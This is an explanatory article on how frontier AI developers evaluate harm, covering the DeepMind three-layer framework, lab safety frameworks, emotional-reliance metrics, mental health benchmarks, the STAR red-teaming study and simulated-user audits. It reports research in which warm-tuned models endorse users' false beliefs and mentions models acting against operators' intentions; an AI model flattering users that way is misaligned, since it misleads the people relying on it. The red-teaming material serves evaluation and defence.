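# Sociotechnical safety evaluation of frontier AI: how developers test for harm across several domains

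## What a sociotechnical safety evaluation is

A safety evaluation of an AI system measures harm that the system could cause or has already caused. A sociotechnical safety evaluation examines the people who use the system and the institutions, markets and public debate it affects, as well as the software itself. AI companies evaluate their strongest ("frontier") models before release and sometimes afterwards, and governments and independent researchers run their own tests. The harms range from help with biological weapons to damage to a user's mental health. Evaluators usually test for one class of harm, called a harm domain, at a time.

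Some evaluations are open-ended, with testers probing a system for any problems they can find. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) divides more directed evaluations into four steps. The evaluator picks a target, such as social bias; chooses an observable measure of it, such as how often an image generator draws a woman when the prompt asks for a nurse; takes the measurement; and judges the result against a standard such as "safe enough". The last step requires value judgments as well as technical skill. The earlier steps also involve value judgments, since someone has to decide which biases to measure, such as bias about jobs.

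### Why a score on the model alone is not enough

Most of the evaluations the DeepMind team found in 2023 tested only the model. Such tests can miss problems that appear when people use the model, as a medical trial shows. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave ten medical scenarios to three language models. They then asked 1,298 members of the UK public to work through the same scenarios, some with the models and others, as a control group, with whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Given the full written scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People who used the models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group. The models alone chose the right next step, from staying at home to calling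 an ambulance, 56.3% of the time. People who used them did so less than 44.2% of the time, about as often as the control group.

The transcripts show where the knowledge was lost. A relevant condition came up in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, depending on the model, partly because people left things out. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only some of the necessary information. Even when the right condition appeared, users often failed to pick it out from the wrong ones. The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain) in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

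Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these results. They tried a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a standard scoring method. Models sometimes scored above 80% on medical exam questions matched to scenarios on which their human users scored below 20%. The researchers also tried simulated users, language models that play the part of a person in a test conversation. The simulated patients got better results than the real people, and the two sets of results were only weakly correlated.

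The models in that trial were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which newer models have long since overtaken, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to current systems. Later trials still show a gap between what models achieve alone and what people achieve with them, but also a real benefit to users. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, GPT-5 alone had the right kidney diagnosis among its top three in 77.1% of cases, compared with 57.5% for clinicians with AI help and 37.2% for clinicians without it. The effect was larger still for the 68 medical students in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, where 77.5% of diagnoses were correct with a model and 32.4% without. How much users benefit from a model's ability seems to depend heavily on who they are, what the task is, and what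 they would otherwise have relied on.

A model may have dangerous knowledge that an unskilled user cannot get much out of, and it may also do harm that its test scores don't reveal. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned language models (trained them further) to sound warm. The warm versions became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a user's false beliefs, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) states more generally that models with comparable capability scores can behave differently enough to produce different outcomes for people.

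### The source of the idea in system safety engineering

American aerospace engineers faced this problem in the 1950s, when military aircraft and ballistic missiles had become too complex to make safe part by part, and they founded the discipline of System Safety. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) builds on their work and argues against the belief that no accident will happen if no component fails, which she considers one of the most pervasive beliefs in engineering.

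Her main example is the Mars Polar Lander. As the spacecraft descended, its landing legs unfolded and produced spurious signals, which was normal and which the designers expected. But the software's specification treated such signals as a sign of touchdown, so the software shut down the descent engines and the spacecraft crashed. The legs worked and the software followed its specification. Leveson calls this a component interaction accident, as opposed to a component failure accident, in which something breaks. More reliable legs or code would not have saved the lander, because the fault lay in how the designers had put the parts together.

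The example draws on a distinction between reliability, which means that a part meets its requirements, and safety, which means that a system has no accidents. Leveson's chemical plant can make its product with perfect reliability while releasing toxic material into the neighbourhood.

Weidinger and colleagues apply this reasoning to AI, where the "parts" include people. The medical trial fits fairly well. The models could name the conditions, the participants had the symptoms in front of them, and much of the trouble arose in the exchange between the two. AI is the harder case, though, because Leveson defines failure relative to requirements, and a general-purpose chatbot has no specification as definite as a landing leg's. Nobody can list in advance what people will ask of it, so even checking each part against its requirements is only partly possible.

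### The three layers

The DeepMind framework divides evaluation into three layers according to what the evaluator examines. Each layer adds context that the one before leaves out.

| Layer | What the evaluator examines | Evidence needed | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model and its technical parts, including training data and filters | Outputs on fixed tests and under deliberate attack; inspection of the data | Whether anyone would believe the output or act on it |
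| Human interaction | People using the system, and what they can do with it | Beliefs, behaviour or task results of human participants; records of real use | Effects that appear only at scale, or that are too small to see in one person |
| Systemic impact | Institutions, markets, public knowledge, whole populations, the natural environment | Population data, pilot releases, impact assessments, forecasts from comparable technologies | How much of an observed change the AI system caused |

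*Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI* (Weidinger and Isaac, 2023) describes the boundaries between the layers as "a matter of degree". Red teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a model behave harmfully, can belong to either of two layers. It is a capability test if the evaluator counts the harmful outputs, but a study of human interaction if the evaluator records how much trouble the human attackers had, because that measures the difficulty a malicious user would face. Tests with simulated users are also close to this boundary. They produce what looks like a conversation with a person, but their results belong to the capability layer because the data include no person's beliefs or actions.

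Society also influences the model. Developers adapt models with the help of human annotators, who label or rate text and images, and the annotators' opinions and backgrounds shape how the model behaves.

Weidinger and colleagues argue that evaluations of the model, its users and society need not happen in that order. Psychologists can study why people over-trust machine advice before a particular model exists. Economists can use earlier technologies to forecast effects on jobs, and a developer can rerun a capability test years after release. Because the layers do not depend on one another's results, the framework does not justify delaying all research on people until a model is on the market. However, some systemic effects, such as a fall in public trust caused by a product, cannot be observed until enough people use it.

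### One harm through all three layers

Weidinger and colleagues use misinformation as their main example. In May 2023 an AI-generated image of an explosion at the Pentagon spread on Twitter. Several news outlets reported the explosion as fact, and the US stock market briefly dipped. The episode involved a false output, people who believed it, and damage beyond those people, and each needs to be measured separately.

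At the capability layer, evaluators can measure factual accuracy by checking a model's statements against Wikipedia, counting how many of them a reliable source supports, or using a benchmark such as TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats falsehoods common in human writing. But falsity is a poor measure of whether an output can mislead people. A video of a cat scuba diving, for example, is false but fools nobody. The DeepMind team therefore adds measures of how realistic an output looks and whether it concerns something that matters, as fake footage of police violence shortly before an election would. These measures help identify which outputs are worth worrying about, but they cannot establish whether anyone believed them.

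Measuring how synthetic material affects people requires human participants. An experimenter can show them real and synthetic material and record how often they tell the two apart, or measure whether exposure changes their views. Evaluators should also test whether people dismiss genuine evidence because they know fakes are common. Labelling could leave readers worse informed even if the system passes every technical test. Research on misinformation has found that when some items are labelled "fake", people tend to rate the unlabelled ones as more accurate, including false ones that nobody has checked.

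Evidence at the systemic layer comes from whole populations. Surveys can track trust in news media over time, and researchers can estimate how much false synthetic content is circulating. Comparing places with different access to an AI system helps isolate its effect. Weidinger and colleagues cite del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2023), who used such differences to study activity on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The concern was that people might stop contributing to a public source of knowledge once they could ask a chatbot in private.

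Results from the layers can differ. A model may produce many falsehoods that few people believe. Another may mislead someone in only one of every ten thousand conversations. That rate would look negligible in an experiment with a thousand participants, but the model would still mislead many people if hundreds of millions used it.

### The documents and the vocabulary

Labs publish most of their information about this work in frontier safety frameworks and system cards. A frontier safety framework is a lab's set of rules, published in advance, for testing its strongest models for severe risks and acting on the results. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Many of the rules say that if a model reaches a certain level of ability, called a capability threshold, the lab must add safeguards or hold back release. Residual risk is the risk that remains with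 the safeguards in place. A system card, which some labs call a model card, is the report that a lab publishes with a particular model. It includes safety test results, which readers can use to look for evidence that the lab followed its framework. Most of that evidence is first-party, meaning that the developer tested its own model. Third-party evaluation is testing by an outside body.

In these documents, it is useful to distinguish a model's capability, which is what it can do, from its propensity, which is how often it shows a harmful behaviour under given conditions. A model might be able to write a manipulative message but almost never do so unless a user asks. To measure either at scale, labs often use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers against written criteria.

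Red teaming can reveal both, but it cannot show that either is absent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the worst behaviour testers find as a lower bound on the worst the model could do, and holds that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. Testers may find nothing harmful only because they had too little time, skill or access.

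Uplift is how much better people do at a harmful task, or a safe stand-in for it, with the model than without it. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) argues that safety research should focus more on uplift and less on whether a model ever produces dangerous content. In the kidney trial, which used a harmless task, AI help raised accuracy from 37.2% to 57.5%, an uplift of 20.3 percentage points. The result can depend heavily on the baseline. The unaided clinicians in that trial had no other resources to consult, but Bean's control group could search the internet, and the models gave no uplift over that baseline.

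Efficacy is how far a model's behaviour changes what people believe or do. Evaluators can easily confuse this with how persuasive people find the model. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided on a donation after advice from a chatbot, advice from another person, or no advice. They rated the chatbots as more trustworthy and more convincing than the human advisors, but final donations did not differ between the three groups. An evaluator who looked only at the ratings would have overestimated the chatbots' influence on donations.

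Many evaluations have low validity, which is the degree to which a test measures the harm it is supposed to measure. Blodgett and colleagues (2021), whom Weidinger and colleagues cite, examined a test of harmful stereotyping that scored the association between pairs of words. One pair was "Norwegian" and "salmon", which is not a harmful stereotype. Other tests measure the right thing in the laboratory, but their results don't carry over to real conditions, as with the medical exam questions. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) attributes part of this difficulty to the fuzzy goals and hard-to-measure outcomes of real tasks, and adds that evaluations with representative numbers of human participants are still uncommon.

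The layers have no fixed order, but it makes sense to start by choosing and defining the harms, which labs do by different rules. Evaluators then test the model without human participants. Next, they run experiments with people, first on whether the model can manipulate them and then on how much it helps someone who means to do harm. After release, they study its effects on users and society. The lab bases its release decision on the evidence available at the time and has to revisit it as more comes in. A reader needs to consider all of this to compare the labs' frameworks, check their evaluations from outside, and judge how much the evidence supports.

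## Choosing the harms to test and defining them

An evaluation will usually miss any harm that nobody decided to look for. Each of the large labs has a broad list of harms, such as fraud and self-harm, for ordinary product testing, and a much shorter list of severe risks that can hold up a release. Comparing labs requires knowing which list a document describes. Anthropic's broad list looks far more comprehensive than OpenAI's list of severe risks, but OpenAI also tests for many harms that its severe-risk list leaves out.

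### Broad lists of harms

Anthropic's *Our approach to understanding and addressing AI harms* (2025) sorts harms by what they damage. It has five dimensions:

- physical: bodily health and well-being
- psychological: mental health and cognitive functioning
- economic: money and property
- societal: communities, institutions and shared systems
- individual autonomy: personal decisions and freedoms

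Within each dimension, Anthropic's staff consider a harm's likelihood, scale and duration, the populations it affects, its causality, how much the technology contributes to it, and whether mitigation is feasible. The company attaches no weights or cut-offs to these factors. When it developed a version of its model Claude that could operate a computer, staff reviewed the kinds of software the model might use. They identified that it could be used for automated fraud on banking platforms, and for phishing and influence operations through communication tools. Anthropic then set stricter enforcement thresholds for computer use.

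The dimensions help staff think of harms but do little to narrow the choice, because almost any harm fits at least one of them. The selection therefore depends on how staff weigh the factors, which outsiders cannot reconstruct from the list.

Academic researchers have proposed a list with a different emphasis. *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* (Solaiman, Talat and colleagues, 2023) names seven categories of social impact to evaluate in a system itself: bias, stereotypes and representational harms; cultural values and sensitive content; disparate performance (the system works worse for some groups); privacy and data protection; financial costs; environmental costs; and the labour costs of data work and content moderation. The last three arise from building and running the system, so testing a model's answers would not reveal them. For example, content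 moderators can be harmed before anyone uses the system. The paper also lists five categories for effects on society, including "trustworthiness and autonomy" and "concentration of authority".

### Short lists of severe risks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the most explicit entry rule. OpenAI tracks a capability, which means testing for it at each major release and preparing safeguards, if the resulting risk meets all five of these criteria:

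- Plausible: there is an identifiable causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.
- Net new: nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale or cost with existing tools (those of 2021, for example) and without frontier AI.
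- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or it is inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

Three capabilities met OpenAI's criteria: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Measurability is a strange criterion, since a harm that is hard to measure may be just as dangerous. OpenAI partly makes up for this with a second tier, Research Categories, for capabilities that don't meet the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. Nuclear and radiological weapons are in this tier because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, even though OpenAI expects nuclear risks to be especially severe.

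The criteria may soon change. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that a new version of the framework was coming. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, still applied the existing framework to the company's newest model.

Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to severe harm, then defines the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to do so (*Frontier Safety Framework*, 2026). This has produced four domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; cyber attacks; harmful manipulation; and a domain that combines machine learning research with misalignment, in which a model acts against its operators' intentions. If nobody foresees a path to harm, the framework will have no capability level to warn of it.

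The two labs also treat slow harms differently. OpenAI excludes harms that are not immediate and can be remedied. Google DeepMind notes that manipulation would cause harm more slowly than other misuse, but keeps it on the list and treats the slowness as a reason to avoid the most burdensome security measures.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help them comply with the EU AI Act, leaves signatories less choice. They must always assess four risks: CBRN threats, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, notes that they must also identify other systemic risks, including risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. Each company still has to decide which of these other risks count as systemic. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), signatories then write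 scenarios of how each risk could arise in the real world.

### How persuasion lost its place

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework tracked persuasion, and the most serious level described a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. The April 2025 version dropped the category. OpenAI argued that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", given its definition of severe harm, and that many of them need society-wide solutions. It pointed to its support for state laws on tracing the origin of AI content. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI would instead address persuasion through the Model Spec (its published rules for its models' behaviour), restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

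Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI would no longer assess, before release, whether its models could manipulate people. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the change a mistake given the growing persuasive power of language models. Courtney Radsch, a fellow at Brookings, objected that it ignored context, since persuasion may be far more dangerous to children, to people who know little about AI, or in authoritarian states. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about a pattern of companies downgrading risks just as their systems get close to posing them. An anonymous safety researcher from outside OpenAI defended the company and considered terms of service a reasonable way to handle persuasion, which is hard to test before release and more amorphous than help with a weapon or a cyberattack.

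His point about testing is a fair reason to keep persuasion out of the tracked categories, which must be measurable, but it does not explain why OpenAI dropped persuasion altogether. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that persuasion was not even a Research Category, which seems to be the strongest criticism. The Research Categories are for capabilities that fail the criteria for tracking, and OpenAI put nuclear weapons there partly because they are hard to study. To leave persuasion out of both tiers, OpenAI needed to hold either that persuasion could not contribute to severe harm or that this kind of framework is the wrong tool for it. OpenAI's published reasons are closer to the second view, but they don't address the extreme case described in its first framework.

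Five months later, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its own framework. To meet legal requirements in California and the EU, OpenAI has since written a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which includes harmful manipulation among its four systemic risks. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk "exploratory" and, unlike for the other three, does not yet estimate its severity or probability. It still believes that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. OpenAI's view of the danger seems to have changed little, even though it includes manipulation under one set of rules and excludes persuasion under another.

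### A worked example: emotional reliance on a chatbot

Emotional reliance is a good test of these rules because it is a serious concern but not an obvious catastrophe. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes the worrying form as exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of real-world relationships, well-being or obligations. OpenAI explicitly decided to include emotional reliance in its product testing, but the other results below are inferences from the wording of each rule.

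| Rule | Result for emotional reliance | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's five dimensions | Included, as a psychological harm and a loss of autonomy | Inference |
| Seven categories of Solaiman and colleagues | No clear place; closer to their societal category "trustworthiness and autonomy" | Inference |
| OpenAI's five criteria | Excluded from severe-risk tracking | Inference |
| OpenAI's baseline product testing | Included since October 2025 | Stated by OpenAI |
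| Google DeepMind's paths to severe harm | Excluded, unless someone exploits the attachment to manipulate users | Inference |
| EU Code of Practice | Not one of the four fixed risks; could enter as a risk to public health | Inference |

OpenAI's five criteria give the least obvious result. A causal path to severe harm is plausible, since a user could withdraw from other people, decline in health and, in the worst case, die. OpenAI already measures something related, though it may not closely track deaths or injuries. Whether the harm is severe enough depends on how injuries are counted. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show possible signs of heightened attachment, or 150,000 in every 100 million. If one in fifty of them came to grave harm, the total would be 3,000, enough to meet the definition of severe harm. But there is no evidence for such a rate, and OpenAI does not specify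 whether thousands of separate injuries add up to one severe harm.

It is also doubtful that emotional reliance is "net new", since people grew attached to companion chatbots such as Replika before 2021, though on a smaller scale. Emotional reliance most clearly fails the last criterion, and failing one is enough for exclusion. It usually develops gradually, and the developer can retrain the model or change the product in the meantime. But a suicide is irremediable, so whether it fails this criterion depends on whether the harm is defined as the attachment or its worst consequence.

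Slowness would not matter under Google DeepMind's rule, but its manipulation domain concerns misuse, which requires a threat actor to be using the model to cause harm. There is no such actor when a lonely user becomes attached to an ordinary chatbot. OpenAI describes harmful manipulation in its legal framework as the "strategic distortion of human behavior", with influence operations and election interference as examples. Unplanned attachment would probably fall outside that description too. A signatory of the EU Code could still list it as a risk to public health, but would first have to judge the effect large enough to be systemic.

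Emotional reliance therefore falls mostly under product testing. In October 2025 OpenAI added it to the standard safety tests for future models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists it as one of six categories of tests for users under 18. With these users, the model should not present itself as a substitute for real relationships. OpenAI's severe-risk framework sets capability thresholds for the tracked categories but none for emotional reliance, so the company has more discretion in responding to a poor result.

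### From a harm to a number

To make a chosen harm countable, the evaluator has to name it, define the construct (the abstract thing the test should capture), pick an observable sign of that construct, and then pick a comparison.

A name such as "emotional reliance" is too vague by itself. CSET breaks an AI harm into four parts: the AI system, the affected entity, the harmful event or potential harm, and the link between the system and the harm. Here the system might be ChatGPT, the affected entity a user, and the harmful event the user's no longer seeing friends. The link can be hard to establish. In CSET's example, a child dials a random number on a phone that has an AI assistant and runs up a large bill, but the assistant had nothing to do with it. Similarly, a person who talks to a chatbot all evening may have withdrawn from friends months earlier, and the chatbot might then be worsening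 the isolation, easing it or having no effect.

A definition of emotional reliance has to separate harm from normal use. OpenAI's definition requires both attachment and harm to the rest of the person's life, so someone who enjoys chatting to a model and has a full social life does not count. OpenAI wrote detailed guides to desired and undesired responses and had mental health clinicians review them, but clinicians who rated responses on mental health, suicide and emotional reliance still agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. A better grading program won't remove all of this disagreement, because part of it is about what a good response is.

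An evaluator can test for emotional reliance in at least three ways: by looking for attachment in what users write, checking whether the model responds well, or following people over time to see whether their lives change. OpenAI's October 2025 figures cover the first two. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* scores emotional reliance in a table of disallowed content, alongside harassment and extremism. This is convenient because a program can grade thousands of responses before release, but the score measures whether the model follows OpenAI's policy, not whether following the policy makes users less dependent.

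The comparison can change the result as much as the sign does. OpenAI reported three improvements in emotional reliance from a single update to GPT-5:

- In recent real traffic, undesired responses fell by about 80% compared with the August version of GPT-5.
- On a set of deliberately difficult conversations, compliance with the policy rose from 50% to 97% compared with the previous GPT-5. Failures therefore fell by 94%.
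- When clinicians rated responses to difficult conversations, they found 42% fewer undesired answers than from the older GPT-4o.

All three results can be true, because they come from different conversations and graders, and the clinicians' comparison also used a different older model. They are evidence that the update improved the responses. None of them compares people who use ChatGPT with similar people who don't, so they don't show whether using it leaves people more isolated than they would otherwise have been.

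When a harm is rare, false alarms can outnumber real cases. Suppose that 150 of 100,000 users are emotionally reliant, and that a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 135 reliant users and about 999 others. The raw count would suggest a rate of 1.1%, more than seven times the true rate, and only 12% of the flagged users would be reliant. A stricter detector would raise fewer false alarms but miss more reliant users. OpenAI acknowledges this trade-off and warns that small differences in measurement can significantly change its figures.

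### How a narrow definition hides a harm

An evaluator who wants to avoid false alarms may count only the clearest cases. For example, if 1,000 people had stopped seeing friends because of a chatbot but only 40 had told it so, an evaluator who counted explicit statements would find 40 cases. If the developer then trained the model to steer away from the subject, the evaluator might find ten the next year, even though all 1,000 people were just as isolated.

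Grading one response at a time can have a similar effect. In one of OpenAI's examples of a good response, the model tells a user who prefers talking to AI over real people that it is there to add to what other people give, not to replace them. It then asks what makes talking to it feel easier. This sensible reply also invites the user to keep talking. A model could pass every such test and still be so pleasant to talk to that someone spends five hours a day with it. An evaluator would have to look at patterns across weeks of use to detect that.

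The unit used to count a harm also matters. OpenAI found possible signs of heightened attachment in 0.15% of weekly users but 0.03% of messages, so publishing only the message figure would make the problem look five times smaller. In legal definitions, the unit can be an incident. The Frontier Governance Framework specifically covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths in a single incident. A thousand deaths after a thousand separate conversations would not meet that test, although they might come under the framework's more general wording about severe harm.

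Widening the definition can create other problems. If every affectionate message counted as emotional reliance, most of the people flagged would be fine, and the developer might make the model colder for everyone. A better approach is to choose a narrow and a broad measure before testing and publish both. The narrow measure could count explicit statements of preferring the model to people, and the broad one could combine hours of use with a survey about time spent with friends. If only the narrow measure falls, little may have changed except the wording of the conversations. Whenever evaluators revise a definition, they should also apply the old one to the new data so they can tell whether a drop from one year to the next comes entirely from the revision.

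## Testing the model without human participants

Evaluators can test a model quickly and cheaply without ordinary users. They put fixed questions to the model, ask experts to attack it, or have a second language model play a user in long conversations with it. Researchers have tried all three methods on mental health, where mistakes can be fatal. Fried and Mills (2026) report in *AI safety gaps* that OpenAI, Google and other companies face lawsuits over people who killed themselves after discussing suicide with AI systems. Mental health is also hard to test because a dangerous reply may be obvious by itself or may look harmless to anyone who hasn't read the earlier messages.

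### Fixed question sets

Multiple-choice exams are the easiest benchmarks to mark, but the best models now get nearly everything right on many of them. Newer health benchmarks give the model a conversation ending with a user's message and have it write the next reply. OpenAI's HealthBench contains 5,000 such conversations, each with its own scoring rubric written by a physician. According to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025), 262 physicians practising in 60 countries helped build it.

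A rubric lists what a good reply should and shouldn't contain, with points for each item. Suppose a user writes that he has hardly slept since his divorce and can't see the point any more. A clinician might award 5 points for asking directly about suicidal thoughts, 3 for suggesting someone to contact and 2 for acknowledging the divorce, and subtract 4 for recommending a drink before bed. A reply that only asks about suicide earns 5 of the 10 available points, and so does one that acknowledges the divorce and suggests a contact but never asks about suicide. Evaluators should therefore publish results for the individual criteria as well as the total.

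OpenAI released a benchmark of this type for mental health on 23 September 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) explains that the company did so because most earlier evaluations concentrated on emergencies and used broad criteria fixed in advance, although people also ask chatbots about everyday stress, difficult relationships and how to support someone else. More than 80 licensed mental health experts worked on the benchmark. DoNews' *OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (2026), a machine-written news brief in Chinese, reports that it contains 1,215 synthetic conversations in 19 languages, with 5,262 weighted criteria. That would average just over four criteria per conversation, so one badly chosen criterion could change a conversation's score a lot.

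Fixed test sets are good for comparing models and for checking whether an update has made a model worse, but they become less useful as models improve. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) compared 20 models on 610 mental health conversations that clinicians had picked from HealthBench, and the leading models were statistically tied. Those models may be equally good, or the test may be too small or too easy to separate them. If each conversation were scored pass or fail, a model that passed about half of the 610 would have a margin of error of about four percentage points. How to interpret a tie matters beyond this study because OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all use HealthBench in the health testing they publish with their models.

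A test may also cover only part of the task. A model can recognise a crisis and still respond badly to it. ELLIS Alicante's *Mental Health Crisis Benchmark and Response Evaluation Datasets* includes one dataset for classifying crises and another of models' responses and their evaluations. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) describes research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer users to resources, a problem that a test of recognition alone would have missed.

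Developers can also train their models on a public test, deliberately or by accident, which raises the scores without making the models safer in general. For this reason, Vowels, Vowels and colleagues (2026), in *K-Bench*, withhold the prompts and scoring examples of their mental health benchmark. As a result, outsiders cannot check them for mistakes.

Even a perfect fixed set of this kind cannot show what the model would have done next, because the user's side of the conversation is already written. The user can't grow more desperate, change the subject or push back when the model says something they dislike.

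### Expert red teaming

Red teamers can adapt to the model's answers, though some red teaming is tightly structured. USC Viterbi's *Can ChatGPT Be Your Therapist?* describes a study in which University of Southern California researchers first looked for recurring problems in models' answers to mental health questions. They then used 120 adversarial questions, each crafted to trigger one of those problems, and a separate group of experts reviewed the answers. This method is good for finding out whether a known problem is common to many models, but poor for finding problems that nobody has noticed.

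Open-ended red teaming is better suited to that, but its results depend on who the testers are and what they think to try. Testers tend to drift towards attacks they already know or that work easily, especially if the evaluator pays them for each success. Adding testers may only produce more of the same attacks.

At Google DeepMind, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) tried to fix this in *STAR* by generating the instructions from a template. Each red teamer received a random combination of up to five parameters: the rule to make the model break, how aggressive to be, a use case such as entertainment, a topic the red teamer had chosen in advance and, for hate speech and stereotypes, a demographic group to target. For example, a red teamer might have to pose as someone looking for information and use moderate pressure to make the model produce a stereotype about Black women. In January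 2024, 225 red teamers produced 8,360 dialogues this way, averaging about 16 turns each.

The researchers compared the topics of these dialogues with those of two earlier red-teaming exercises, one by Anthropic and one at the hacker conference DEF CON, and with those of real conversations in which users had flagged a model's behaviour as undesirable. The percentages below are calculated from the paper's counts and cover six of its twenty topics.

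| Topic | Anthropic | DEF CON | STAR | Flagged by real users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for help with malicious acts | 21.2% | 0.9% | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Passwords and account security | 0.2% | 12.3% | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| Gender and race bias, women | 3.7% | 1.2% | 25.5% | 2.1% |
| Racism | 2.0% | 2.1% | 16.2% | 1.7% |
| Medical and wellness | 3.7% | 3.8% | 14.2% | 3.9% |
| Advice and recommendations | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 30.1% |

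Hackers targeted passwords, while STAR's testers targeted bias because their instructions told them to. The table counts attempts, so it can't show which attacks succeeded, and the exercises differed in their instructions as well as their testers. Still, the DEF CON results contain very little about bias, and STAR's contain very little about account security. All three exercises barely covered ordinary advice, the largest topic in the conversations that users flagged. Many of those complaints were probably about unhelpful answers rather than safety, but a distressed user is also likely to run into trouble when asking for advice.

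STAR also matched raters to the dialogues they judged. Medical professionals rated the medical dialogues, and members of a demographic group normally rated attacks on that group. To test the effect of matching, Weidinger and colleagues gave some dialogues to raters from outside the group, and found that matched raters gave more sensitive annotations. People who have heard a slur all their lives are more likely to notice a veiled version of it, but the finding doesn't prove that matched raters were more accurate, since there is no independent standard for whether a remark is demeaning.

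Two raters scored each dialogue on a four-point scale and explained their scores. If the scores differed by two points or more, a third rater read both explanations and added a score. The researchers kept all three scores instead of taking a majority vote, which can discard the judgment of the one rater who understood the remark.

More recent research suggests that these choices still get too little attention. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 practitioners who design or evaluate red-teaming datasets. The practitioners' disciplinary backgrounds influenced whether they treated the work as open exploration or as a classification task. Their ideas of risk also led them to overlook the context of use, the type of interaction and the particular user. Widely used datasets define harm differently. AdvBench counts violations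 of a model's safety constraints, while HarmBench uses a standard list of categories such as violence and self-harm. Neither definition is enough to determine how to grade a correct answer about the lethal dose of a common painkiller, which may be fine for a nurse but dangerous for someone who has just described a suicide plan.

Failures are usually reported as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produced a harmful output. This rate depends on the attackers' skill and persistence as well as on the model. Even if 300 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate of such attempts could still be about 1% at 95% confidence, and other kinds of attack could succeed far more often. For a mental health evaluation, STAR's approach would suggest recruiting clinicians, people who have lived through a crisis and experienced attackers, and reporting what each group found.

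### Long conversations with simulated users

A simulated user can hold the same conversation with dozens of models in an afternoon, which would be too slow and expensive with human red teamers. The evaluator writes a persona for the simulated user and lets it exchange messages with the model under test. An LLM judge then grades the transcript.

The simulated user's persona determines what the test can find. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) uses a method called SIM-VAIL, in which each simulated user combines a psychological vulnerability with a conversational intention. One is depressed and consistently plays down suicidal thoughts. Another has paranoid experiences and wants the chatbot to agree that someone is watching him. These users are harder for a chatbot to handle than someone who announces a crisis in the first message.

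Vowels and colleagues built K-Bench from 200 case descriptions, most of which involve suicide, self-harm, domestic violence or substance misuse. The conversations run for up to 20 turns, so a risk can emerge slowly or turn out to accompany another one. The researchers tested 125 configurations of 33 models, each a particular combination of model, instructions and reasoning setting. Almost all did very well on clinical judgement, where the average score was 99.8 out of 100. Scores for risk exploration, which measures how well a model finds out more about the danger, averaged 79.9 and ranged from 22.1 to 93.1. An overall score would have hidden most of this variation, since even the worst configuration got 81 overall.

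Transluce, a San Francisco non-profit that studies AI behaviour, published a larger evaluation in August 2026. It generated more than 50,000 conversations, each about 20 messages long, between 77 model variants released from May 2024 to July 2026 and 157 simulated users experiencing suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Automated judges graded 14 behaviours, which Transluce defined and validated with more than 30 clinical experts. Seven of these have a well-understood effect on people in crisis, while the rest are less clear-cut and were identified by Transluce during the evaluation.

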